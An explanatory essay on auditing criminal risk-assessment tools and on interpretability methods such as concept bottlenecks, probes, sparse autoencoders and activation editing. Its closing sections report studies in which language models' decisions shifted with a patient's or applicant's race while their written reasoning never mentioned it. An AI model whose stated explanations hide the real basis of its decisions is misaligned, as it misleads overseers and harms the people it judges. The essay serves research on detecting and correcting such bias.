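In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two established risk instruments. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation, which is a large difference. Prison officers do not work for one side in a trial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. The experiment still shows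 that a published scoring guide does not guarantee consistent scores, even from specialists. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of fitting intentions, and better access to the file would not solve it.

Agencies can measure how closely officers agree without examining the model's inner workings. They can have a second officer score a random sample of people without seeing the first officer's answers, then look for the factors on which the two differ most. Those factors need clearer definitions or should be dropped.

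### Glenn Rodríguez and the unknown weight

Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole in New York after a COMPAS assessment that contained an answer he disputed. He could not find out how much weight the answer carried. Singh and Castillo cite Rebecca Wexler's 2017 *Washington Monthly* article, *Code of Silence*, on cases in which record-keeping errors contributed to the refusal of parole despite substantial progress in rehabilitation.

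Rodríguez thought one answer was wrong, but he could not change it himself or show the parole board that it mattered. Suppose the invented tool from earlier had given him a score of 60 per cent, with a cut-off of 50 per cent for the high band. If the disputed answer had a weight of 0.1, removing it would lower the score to 57 per cent and he would stay in the high band. If it had a weight of 1, the score would fall to 35 per cent and he would move to medium. Without knowing the weight, neither he nor the board could tell whether the disputed answer affected his risk band.

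Answering this question would not require the vendor to publish the formula. Staff could rerun the software with the other answer, as in the random forest example, and give both results to the board. The board would then know whether the dispute was worth a hearing, though not which answer was true. An agency could offer this whenever someone disputes an input, if its vendor contract allows it.

### Thresholds and bands

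Experts chose RisCanvi's original cut-offs, and a 2011 revision changed them. A 2017 revision introduced new formulas and cut-offs for general reoffending and breach of sentence, which nobody had updated by the time of the audit. Dribia Data Research advised the department to have experts review the cut-offs, and warned against leaving the choice to an algorithm that optimises a statistic, because choosing them requires knowledge of how staff use the tool.

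The auditors' figures for general reoffending show what is at stake. On the full assessment, they first counted only the high band as a prediction of reoffending, then counted high and medium together. Applied to 1,000 released prisoners, of whom 300 reoffend, their error rates give these results:

| Bands counted as a warning | Reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
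| High only | 56 | 244 | 45 |
| High and medium | 110 | 190 | 121 |

The wider definition correctly flags 54 more people who reoffend and wrongly flags 76 more who do not. The extra false positives may be acceptable if a medium rating leads to an offer of drug treatment, but they are much harder to justify if it leads to a refusal of parole. The auditors left these consequences out of their calculations. The figures are also estimates, because the auditors had to apply the current formula to people released in 2015, before it came into use.

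Moving the cut-off at which a tool reports a risk can't repair a weak score. Ara reported that two academics who studied violence in Catalan prisons similarly advised the government to improve what counts as a risk factor, not just change the cut-off.

A reviewer also has to confirm that the software uses the cut-off the agency approved. In the RisCanvi screening for breach of sentence, the documented cut-off was 3.20, but the running code used 0.97. Dribia Data Research found this only after getting access to the code in the second phase of its audit. The code had no technical documentation, and any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. Prison officials might therefore have the authority to set a threshold but no practical way to change it or to verify that someone else had.

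### After the score

Prison staff, including social workers, psychologists and lawyers, consider the risk band in their own evaluation, which the courts may then use when deciding on parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* notes that these professionals may disagree with the result, though they usually don't.

Staff disagreement with a tool's score may not be enough to protect the prisoner. Singh and Castillo cite reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi rating and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still quoted the original score to oppose release. An agency could reduce this risk by including the correction and the reasons for it wherever the original score appears in a court file.

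Sterz and colleagues warn that a high score can anchor a judge, making them more alert to facts that support it. One remedy is to withhold the score until the judge has formed a view of the case. They also see a danger in requiring written reasons for every departure from a score. This may make people more careful, but someone who expects trouble explaining a correction may decide not to make it. Requiring reasons for following a score as well as for rejecting it would at least make the burden equal.

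### Two audits of RisCanvi

Outside auditors can check several stages, but their findings depend on what they can access. Dribia Data Research worked with the Catalan authorities and had internal data and, later, the source code. It reported that the tool ranks people about as well as comparable instruments elsewhere. According to Ara, the Justice Department has cited the audit as evidence of a "robust predictive capacity". Dribia also found the undocumented code and the mismatched cut-off.

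Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* describes an adversarial audit of RisCanvi based on interviews and public data on prisoners and reoffending. Eticas concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair enough. It found that prisoners lacked legal support and often did not know their risk classification, that professionals did not fully understand how the tool worked, and that results changed in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

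Antonio Andrés Pueyo, whose team designed the original formulas, objected that Eticas had used data from 2015 and that the tool had changed considerably since. Euronews reported one example he gave, that RisCanvi began distinguishing between types of reoffending in 2016. That is hard to reconcile with Dribia Data Research's history of the tool, which says it had separate formulas for four behaviours from the start and still used the 2010 weights for three of them. The age of the data is a fair objection to the statistics, though it also applies to the other audit's results on reoffending after release. It matters less for what prisoners and staff said in interviews about their own understanding.

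Even when an audit finds no serious bias, a court needs to see the error rates and the auditor's definition of bias. Dribia Data Research compared error rates between groups and treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. For general reoffending on the full assessment, people under 30 who did not reoffend were wrongly rated high risk 1.20 times as often as older people, which is the upper limit of that range. Spanish prisoners were wrongly rated high risk about 1.8 times as often as foreigners. The auditors did not count this as discrimination against a protected group, because the errors fell more heavily on the Spanish majority. Singh and Castillo describe the same audit as finding significant disparities between nationals and foreigners.

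### What remains inside the model

These checks can catch a false entry, an unsuitable label, an unapproved cut-off or a correction that never reaches the court, but they can't show how the model combines correct inputs. Rerunning the software with only one answer changed shows how that answer affects one person's result. For the prison-violence formula, this is almost a full explanation, because each answer adds the same number of points for everyone who gives it. In a random forest or neural network, the effect of one answer can depend on all the others. With 43 factors and only two possible answers to each, there are about 8.8 trillion combinations, far too many to test one by one.

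Rerunning the model also doesn't let a reviewer correct anything between the inputs and the score. Suppose a network has combined a prisoner's job history, debts and family contacts into an internal value that works like a judgement that he has no stable home. That judgement could be wrong even if every input is accurate, because he has a place in supported housing that the inputs don't cover. A caseworker who knows this can fix the error inside the model only if the model contains an identifiable value for housing and uses it to calculate the score.

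## Training a network to pass through named intermediate concepts

The caseworker who knew about the supported housing could correct the network only if it had a value for housing and used that value in the score. Developers can build a network that has to work this way. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took up an older idea from image recognition. The network first predicts a short list of concepts chosen by people, then calculates its output from those predictions alone. The list is the bottleneck because the raw record can affect the output only through it.

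The design is useful mainly when the raw record is a photograph or a long file of notes. The PSA does not need it because its nine factors are already named facts that a person can look up.

### A correction worked by hand

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder *g* turns the raw input *x* into predicted concepts *ĉ*, and a predictor *f* turns those concepts into the output *ŷ*:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

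Suppose a probation service trains such a network on old case files, which its staff have marked for three concepts. The encoder then reads a new defendant's file and gives each concept a value between 0 and 1. The predictor is a logistic formula like the one in the first section, with invented weights:

| Concept | Value from the encoder | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable housing (*c*₁) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
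| Prior violence (*c*₂) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Missed court dates (*c*₃) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The total is −2 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55, in the high band under the cut-offs used earlier. An officer checks the file and finds that its only violent incident is an assault in which the defendant was the victim. She changes prior violence to 0, which lowers the total to −0.7 and the score to 0.33, in the medium band. Replacing an intermediate value and recalculating the score is called an intervention.

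The officer knew a fact about the case and did not have to know how much weight to give it. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to correct a concept instead of overriding the output. A specialist may see that one finding is wrong without knowing how all the findings combine.

If a charity finds the defendant a flat, and the officer sets unstable housing to 0 and leaves the other two concepts at their original values, the score falls from 0.55 to 0.45. This drop shows how the model's output depends on the housing value. It is not evidence that housing people reduces reoffending because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a concept can help to predict an outcome without causing it.

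### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires the raw input, the true value of each concept (*c*) and the outcome (*y*) for each past case. Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. Below, *L*₍C₎ is the error in predicting the concepts and *L*₍Y₎ is the error in predicting the outcome.

- Independent training chooses *g* to minimise *L*₍C₎(*g*(*x*), *c*) and separately chooses *f* to minimise *L*₍Y₎(*f*(*c*), *y*), using the true concepts.
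- Sequential training chooses *g* in the same way, then trains *f* on the encoder's predictions by minimising *L*₍Y₎(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).
- Joint training chooses both at once by minimising *L*₍Y₎(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* *L*₍C₎(*g*(*x*), *c*), where *λ* sets how much the concepts count.

Suppose the encoder often misclassifies victims of violence as offenders. Under independent training, the predictor isn't trained on these errors, so it gives violence its full weight. Under sequential training, it can learn to rely less on the encoder's unreliable value for violence. Joint training is more troubling for a court because the encoder can change what it counts as "prior violence" if the change improves the forecast of rearrest.

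Koh and colleagues tested the methods on grading arthritis from knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on telling apart 200 species of bird in photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They compared the methods with an ordinary network that did not use the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in the arthritis grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
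| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The X-rays were a favourable case because radiologists use those same ten concepts to decide the grade, whereas no agreed list of concepts determines who will reoffend.

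Corrections helped on both tasks. Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, probably because its predictor had learned from true values. In one joint model with a very low *λ*, however, supplying the true values made the predictions slightly worse, so an officer who entered a correct fact into a similar risk tool could make its prediction less accurate.

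Accuracy alone does not show how much a tool's predictions will improve when a person corrects its intermediate concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced the X-ray predictor with a simpler, linear one, accuracy before any correction was similar but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. An agency buying such a tool should therefore ask for the results of test corrections as well as error rates. The published results are also optimistic about how well people would make corrections, since the simulated expert always supplied the value recorded in the dataset.

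### Leakage

A concept's value can carry information that its name does not mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the encoder gives these values for unstable housing to 400 people in old files:

| Group | True housing | Value from the encoder | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people under 25 | Unstable | 0.9 | 90 |
| 100 people aged 25 or over | Unstable | 0.6 | 50 |
| 200 people of all ages | Stable | 0.1 | 60 |

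Every value is correct when rounded to yes or no, so the network scores perfectly on a test of concept accuracy. But among people with unstable housing, the decimals also reveal who is under 25, and the predictor can use that information. If an officer corrects a young man's housing value from 0.9 to 0, she also unknowingly deletes what it recorded about his age. In a real file, the hidden fact might be the person's neighbourhood, which can act as a proxy for race.

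The usual way to define leakage is with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the definition for a predicted concept *Ĉ*, its true value *C* and the outcome *Y*. The concept leaks information about the outcome if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

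In the example, true housing status provides about 0.12 bits of information about rearrest, and the encoder's housing value provides about 0.19. The excess, about 0.07 bits, is leakage. A value can also leak information about another concept, for example if the housing value partly reveals whether someone has missed court.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed both kinds of leakage in a small artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was yes if either concept was true. When they trained the parts independently and rounded the concepts to 0 or 1, the first concept's values before rounding stayed close to the truth. With joint training, its values varied with the second concept and with the answer. When they reduced *λ* to 0.01, the distribution of the first concept's values looked more like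 that of the answer than that of the concept itself.

On real data, researchers can only estimate leakage. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, train two simple classifiers to predict the outcome, one from the true concepts and the other from the network's values for them. If the network's values predict the outcome better, they must contain information beyond those concepts. The researchers start with one concept, add the others one at a time and average the gaps in favour of the network's values. In their example, a network's value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

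Parisini and colleagues reported that their own two scores, one for each kind of leakage, predicted well how different models would respond to corrections, and better than earlier measures did. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested another measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to calculate it. A vendor's claim of "low leakage" would therefore mean little unless the vendor named the measure and provided the true concept labels needed to repeat the measurement.

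### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to train the parts separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) that independent training may be the only way to get the design's intended benefits. Parisini and colleagues say that independently trained models limited to yes-or-no concepts by definition cannot leak. Rounding to yes or no may not be enough on its own, because under joint training an encoder could still use a doubtful yes or no to signal something else.

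This strictness can greatly reduce accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the bird photographs in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. The strict version identified 64.4 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 70.8 per cent for a joint model that passed on decimals and 91.9 per cent for an ordinary network.

Galliamov and colleagues add a training penalty for information about the raw input that the concepts retain, while rewarding information about the outcome. The better of their two versions raised the strict model's accuracy on birds to 69.1 per cent and the joint model's to 72.7 per cent, and they report much less leakage. Their results on a dataset of animal photographs are mixed, although they describe the gains as consistent. The strict model's accuracy on that dataset fell from 83.6 to 83.4 per cent with one version of the penalty and to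 82.3 per cent with the other.

Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that removing all leakage is the right aim. A list of concepts is complete if the raw record adds no information about the outcome once the concepts are known. Few real lists are close to complete, and a network confined to an incomplete one must either predict badly or carry the missing information through leakage. He proposes accepting leakage as benign if the model still responds properly to corrections, and training the model to predict well after someone has corrected every concept.

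This trade-off may be sensible for a doctor, who mainly wants the right diagnosis. But a court also has to know whether a forbidden factor affected the score, and a model can respond well to every correction while an unnamed part of it tracks the defendant's neighbourhood. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that networks may learn shortcuts that violate fairness, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

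Some designs openly add unnamed values to carry the information missing from the concepts. The network calculates these values and passes them to the predictor along with the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that this makes it impossible to fully correct one concept, because the unnamed values may also carry information about it. If the officer sets prior violence to 0 and an unnamed value still reflects violence, part of the error remains in the score.

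Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to solve this by learning how the named and unnamed values vary together. When someone corrects a concept, the model shifts the unnamed values too. With one of each, the rule is:

new unnamed value = old unnamed value + (covariance ÷ variance of the concept) × change in the concept

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, lowering the concept by 2 units lowers the unnamed value by 1. Marcou and colleagues tested the design on photographs of birds, keeping 22 of 112 concepts, and of animals, keeping 9 of 85. They report that it predicted better than competing designs and that corrections still worked. However, the shift is only a statistical guess, because it moves the unnamed value towards what is typical of people without a violent record, even if this defendant is not typical.

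A network can also give a concept the correct value based on the wrong evidence. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the relevant parts of a bird in a photograph, and the values of several concepts that depended on those parts rose instead of falling. The network still named the species correctly. They propose a score for how coherently a network's internal features support each concept, but acknowledge that a high score does not prove the features rest on the right evidence. An auditor could try the same test on a case file by deleting every passage about housing and checking whether the value for housing changes.

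### Making an existing network open to correction

An agency may already have a network that nobody trained on concepts. Laguna and colleagues devised a way to correct one, given a small set of cases with concept labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a probe to read the concepts from the network's internal values.
2. When a user corrects a concept, find the internal values closest to the original ones from which the probe would read the corrected concept.
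3. Put these new values into the network and let it calculate the rest.

Suppose a network has two internal values, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the probe calculates prior violence as 0.2*z*₁ + 0.1*z*₂ − 0.2. For a defendant with *z*₁ = 5 and *z*₂ = 2, the result is 1. An officer corrects this to 0, and the nearest internal values that give 0 are *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0. If the rest of the network calculates the score as 0.1*z*₁ + 0.05*z*₂, the correction lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1. But if the rest calculates it as 0.5 + 0.1*z*₁ − 0.2*z*₂, the score stays at 0.6. The probe found the concept in both cases, but the second network doesn't use it to calculate the score.

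Something similar may have happened with real chest X-rays. Laguna and colleagues trained networks to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then corrected specific findings taken from radiologists' reports. The corrections did not help, although they did with an ordinary network on animal photographs, where the concepts are closely tied to the answer.

Laguna and colleagues defined intervenability as the average fall in prediction error after a correction, and trained the later layers of the network further to increase it. The X-ray network then responded to corrections better than a concept bottleneck model did. Its accuracy without corrections also improved, from an AUC of 0.789 to 0.808. On artificial data, the method still worked with as little as 0.5 per cent of the original labelled cases.

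This would take much less work than marking thousands of files, but the further training changes the model. A defendant scored by the old network could not use the new one to show why he received his score, though he could ask the agency to score him again.

### An experiment with 705 people

In these studies, the corrections came from a dataset. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested what people do when they can make corrections themselves. They recruited participants online for two studies and analysed the answers of 705 people. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 judged which of two sparrow species was in a photograph.

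Each task used six concepts. Those for the emails were matters of interpretation, such as time pressure and "operational tone". Those for the sparrows were visible features, such as a striped chest. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four conditions:

- no help from the model;
- the model's answer only;
- the answer and the concepts the model had detected;
- the answer and the concepts, with the option of changing a concept and seeing the new answer.

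Everyone classified ten items. The model was right about eight, so a person who always copied it would have scored 80 per cent. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

| Condition | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts, with corrections | 83% | 83% |

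With the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but there was no reliable difference between the three. Seeing the concepts partly protected people from the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts but could not change them answered correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the model's answer.

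With the sparrows, both groups that saw the concepts did better than people without help. The group that saw only the answer also did better, but by too little to rule out chance. However, neither concept group reliably outperformed the answer-only group. Much of the benefit came from items the model got right, on which people without help scored 74 per cent and people who saw the concepts scored about 90 per cent.

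More than a third of the participants who could make corrections never made one (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). When these people were excluded, accuracy on the sparrows was 86 per cent, and the advantage over the answer-only group was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). Excluding them made no difference with the emails. Participants got 88 per cent of sparrows right when they had made at least one correction and 79 per cent when they had made none. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent.

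The advantage among active users is weaker evidence than the comparison between the four conditions, because people chose whether to make changes, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain the whole effect, since leaving out inactive users made no difference with the emails.

Participants were fairly good at choosing which concepts to correct, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. They changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones with the sparrows, and 22 and 9 per cent with the emails, which were the harder set. People who used the corrections also rated the model lower on one question about trust, whether it could do the task better than a novice. That may be a healthy reaction to seeing its mistakes.

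Bogani and colleagues conclude that the design is most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and when people use the corrections. Neither task involved legal decisions, and the participants were not officials. They worked through ten short items rather than a caseload, and faced no complaint or appeal if they left an error uncorrected. Field evidence on judges' use of risk scores is a better guide to how often officials depart from a tool, but the experiment gives some idea of what a correction screen can add.

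### Statute, charge and penalty

The closest legal counterpart to a concept bottleneck predicts court decisions rather than reoffending. In 2018, Zhong and colleagues introduced TopJudge, which predicts the relevant statute, the charge and the penalty from a description of the facts. This order follows the reasoning of judges in civil-law countries such as China and Germany, who first decide which articles of law apply, then the charge and then the sentence (*Legal Judgment Prediction via Multi-Perspective Bi-Feedback Network*, 2019). According to *Sequential Multi-task Learning with Task Dependency for Appeal Judgment Prediction* (2022), which extends the approach to appeals, developers can easily redefine the stages for other legal systems.

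These intermediate labels are much easier to obtain than labels for unstable housing, because written judgments usually contain them. The labels also have a settled legal meaning. If the network selects an article on robbery when the facts describe a theft without force, a lawyer can see the mistake and challenge it.

The labels' effect on the accuracy of the predictions is less clear. The survey *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024) reports that LADAN, a later system built to distinguish easily confused articles of law, predicted all three outputs better than earlier methods. But this compares whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the staged design.

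Errors at one stage also carry through to later ones. Suppose a network finds the right statute in 90 per cent of cases, the right charge in 90 per cent of those, and the right penalty in 60 per cent of those. It then gets all three right in about 49 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6). If a lawyer corrected every wrong statute before the later stages ran, the figure would rise to 54 per cent.

The bi-feedback network is designed to catch these errors automatically by using later predictions to check earlier ones. For instance, a predicted charge of theft would count against a predicted article on assault. This can expose a contradiction, but if the network misinterprets the facts at the start, the article and the charge may agree and both be wrong.

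A network's final output can also bypass a named stage, so the stage is not necessarily a bottleneck. Networks that predict several things at once often use one encoding of the facts for all of them. Koh and colleagues note that if the final output is calculated directly from this shared encoding, correcting a concept has no effect on it. If the output draws on both the concept and the encoding, the correction has only part of its proper effect. Before a defence lawyer relies on a corrected charge to challenge a predicted sentence, somebody has to check how the network connects the charge to the sentence.

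Developers have also simplified the cases they test these systems on. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) notes that the TopJudge datasets leave out cases with several defendants or several charges, and include only charges that occur more than 100 times. One of the datasets still contains 175,744 cases. *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021) reduces the penalty to three types (fixed-term imprisonment, life imprisonment and death), so its penalty predictions do not distinguish a six-month term from a ten-year one.

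Rosen and Culotta's model of American criminal cases predicts one hearing at a time using the recorded outcomes of earlier hearings, so it doesn't pass errors from stage to stage. The model has no named intermediate concepts, but Rosen and Culotta extracted its 20 kinds of outcome from clerks' notes with text-matching rules and found no mistakes in a manual check of 100 entries. This suggests that developers could label some procedural concepts, such as whether bond was set, without paying staff to read every file.

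### Concepts that nobody can settle

As with the hostility factor in RisCanvi, no document can settle whether a defendant has an "antisocial attitude". If a risk tool includes that concept, its labels have to come from earlier assessors, and the encoder learns to reproduce those assessors' judgments. High concept accuracy would then mean that the network agrees with the assessors, who may not agree with one another. When an officer changes the concept's value from 0.7 to 0.2, it is not obvious whether she is correcting an error or replacing someone else's opinion with her own.

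Research on concept bottlenecks has not resolved this problem. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers and judged that eight contain subjective concepts and at least six have noisy labels. The datasets cover subjects such as birds, faces, skin lesions and restaurant reviews, and none comes from a court. Many researchers now have language models define or label the concepts, which is cheaper, but Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the resulting noise is hard to measure. A language model that labels attitudes from probation notes would also depend on the officer's choice of words.

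An agency could require every concept to be a fact that a record can confirm. This would fit the findings of Bogani and colleagues, whose participants gained more from corrections when the concepts were visible features. But the file would still contain the notes that once led assessors to record an antisocial attitude. If those notes help predict rearrest and no listed concept covers them any longer, a jointly trained encoder can carry the same judgement in small differences in the score for "unstable housing", where neither the officer nor the defendant would think to dispute it.

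## Reading the inner stages of a network not built to be read

Most neural networks have no list of named concepts between the record and the score. An expert with access to such a network can still examine its internal values, and may be able to work out a defendant's race or poverty from them even though neither was an input. This doesn't show that those facts affected the score, which is harder to establish.

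### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the input from a network's internal values. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's use in language research, where the fact is usually a linguistic property. A linear probe, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it, has this form:

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of internal values at one layer of the network. The probe learns the weights *W* and the constant *b* from labelled examples, without changing the network, and *g* turns the total into a prediction.

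Suppose a network scores defendants from probation officers' notes, and researchers know which of 2,000 past defendants were poor. They train a probe on half of the files, using two internal values:

probability of poverty = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)), where *t* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.5

For a defendant with values of 1.5 and 0.5, *t* is 2 and the probability is 0.88. On the other 1,000 files, the probe is right 85 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of those defendants were poor, always answering "poor" would be right 70 per cent of the time, so the probe has detected some information about poverty, but less than its accuracy suggests.

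A probe may find information that the later layers don't use. In the earlier example, both networks had a readable value for prior violence, but only one used it in the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that internal values can contain information left over from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with artificial data. One dataset included a property that varied at random, so it could not help with the network's task. Probes still detected it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information but did the main task just as well. A large network that takes home addresses as input may therefore hold much information about race that has no effect on anyone's score.

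A probe's failure to find information in a network proves little. The information may be absent, or it may be stored in a form too complicated for the probe's linear formula to detect. A vendor who reports that a probe could not find race in its network has ruled out only the simplest way of storing it.

### Separating mixed signals

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the internal value that represents it and seeing whether the output changes. Finding that value can be hard, because a single unit in a large network may respond to several unrelated patterns.

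A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts the internal values *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries should be zero, and then rebuilds the original values from that list. In a common version, training minimises:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*z*ᵢ|, where *ĥ* = *Wz* + *b*

The first term is the error in the rebuilt values. The second is a penalty for every entry in use, and *λ* sets its weight. People choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck before training, whereas a person or a language model labels each entry in a sparse autoencoder after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

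The sparsity penalty can remove weak signals from the autoencoder's list. Suppose a trace of race in a file has a strength of 0.1 and the penalty's weight, *λ*, is 0.2. Leaving the trace out adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so training favours leaving it out. The trace is still in the original network, where it can affect the score, but an expert who reads only the list will miss it.

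The labels can also be wrong for a particular kind of document. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied existing autoencoders to two Gemma 2 language models processing hospital discharge summaries. One entry with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in the summaries. Ahsan and Wallace had to use a language model to write new labels from clinical text, and an agency would probably need to do the same for probation files.

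### Race and predicted belligerence

Ahsan and Wallace then trained a probe on the autoencoder's entries to predict whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive single entry had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

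To test whether this entry affected the output, the researchers increased it while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked each model whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, a question close to the ones risk tools answer. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing an entry associated with white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models also had to explain their answers, and none of the explanations mentioned race.

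These large effects came from deliberately turning the entry up, and it may have far less effect for an ordinary patient. The researchers had chosen the size of the increase using a separate set of summaries, looking for one that produced many "yes" answers without making the text unnatural.

Turning such entries off gives a better idea of their normal role. Turning them off worked well when the models invented stories about patients with a given condition. The smaller model made 88 per cent of its cocaine patients Black. Turning off the one entry reduced this to 46 per cent, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64 per cent.

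Turning off race-related entries hardly worked on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models pairs of medical cases that differed only in the patient's stated race, and asked about a diagnosis or pain medication. The answers differed by race in all five tests. Turning off every entry labelled as race-related (seven in one model, nine in the other) left the gap unchanged in three tests and reduced it slightly in two. Simply telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

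Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complicated cases race may be spread over many values and mixed with medical concepts. The same could happen with a criminal file, where race could be mixed with prior arrests and addresses. So if an expert switches off the "race" entry and the score doesn't change, race may still have played a part.

In circuit tracing, researchers try to follow the whole path from input to output. They link entries from layer to layer and draw a graph of which entries raised or lowered which others for a particular input. For a defendant, the graph might run from a street name to "poor area", then to "unstable housing", then to the score. A complete graph would list the intermediate stages in his case, but in practice the graph is built from the same entries, so it has the same doubtful labels and missing signals.

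Ahsan and Wallace used a calculation from this research that estimates how much each entry contributes to the answer. No race-related entry contributed more than about 0.07 on their scale. The racial differences on that scale ranged from 0.15 to 0.51, which suggests that much of the effect came through values nobody had labelled as race.

### An experiment on job applicants

Editing internal values worked much better in a study of hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which applicants to interview. The versions of each résumé differed only in details that signalled race or gender, such as the applicant's name. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

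With a simple prompt, the warnings kept the gaps in interview rates small. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's company description did not remove the bias.

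The effect was hard to predict. With Meta's description, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second language model to search the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, and found none. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning mentioned neither in any of these cases.

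Their remedy was to edit the internal values. They ran made-up decision scenarios through each model, averaged the internal values for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for race or gender. During screening, they moved every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

In this formula, *v* is the list of internal values, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v*·*u* is the applicant's position along it and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and the groups' average positions are 4 and 2, so *b* = 3. An applicant with *v* = (5, 2.5) has a position of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. The edit subtracts 2*u* to move this applicant to position 3, giving (3.8, 0.9). It would move another applicant at position 1 up to 3, but leave the differences between the two applicants in other directions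 unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had derived the direction from other clues. The edit also reduced the models' general ability. On a standard knowledge test, three models' scores fell by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and a fourth's fell by 3.7.

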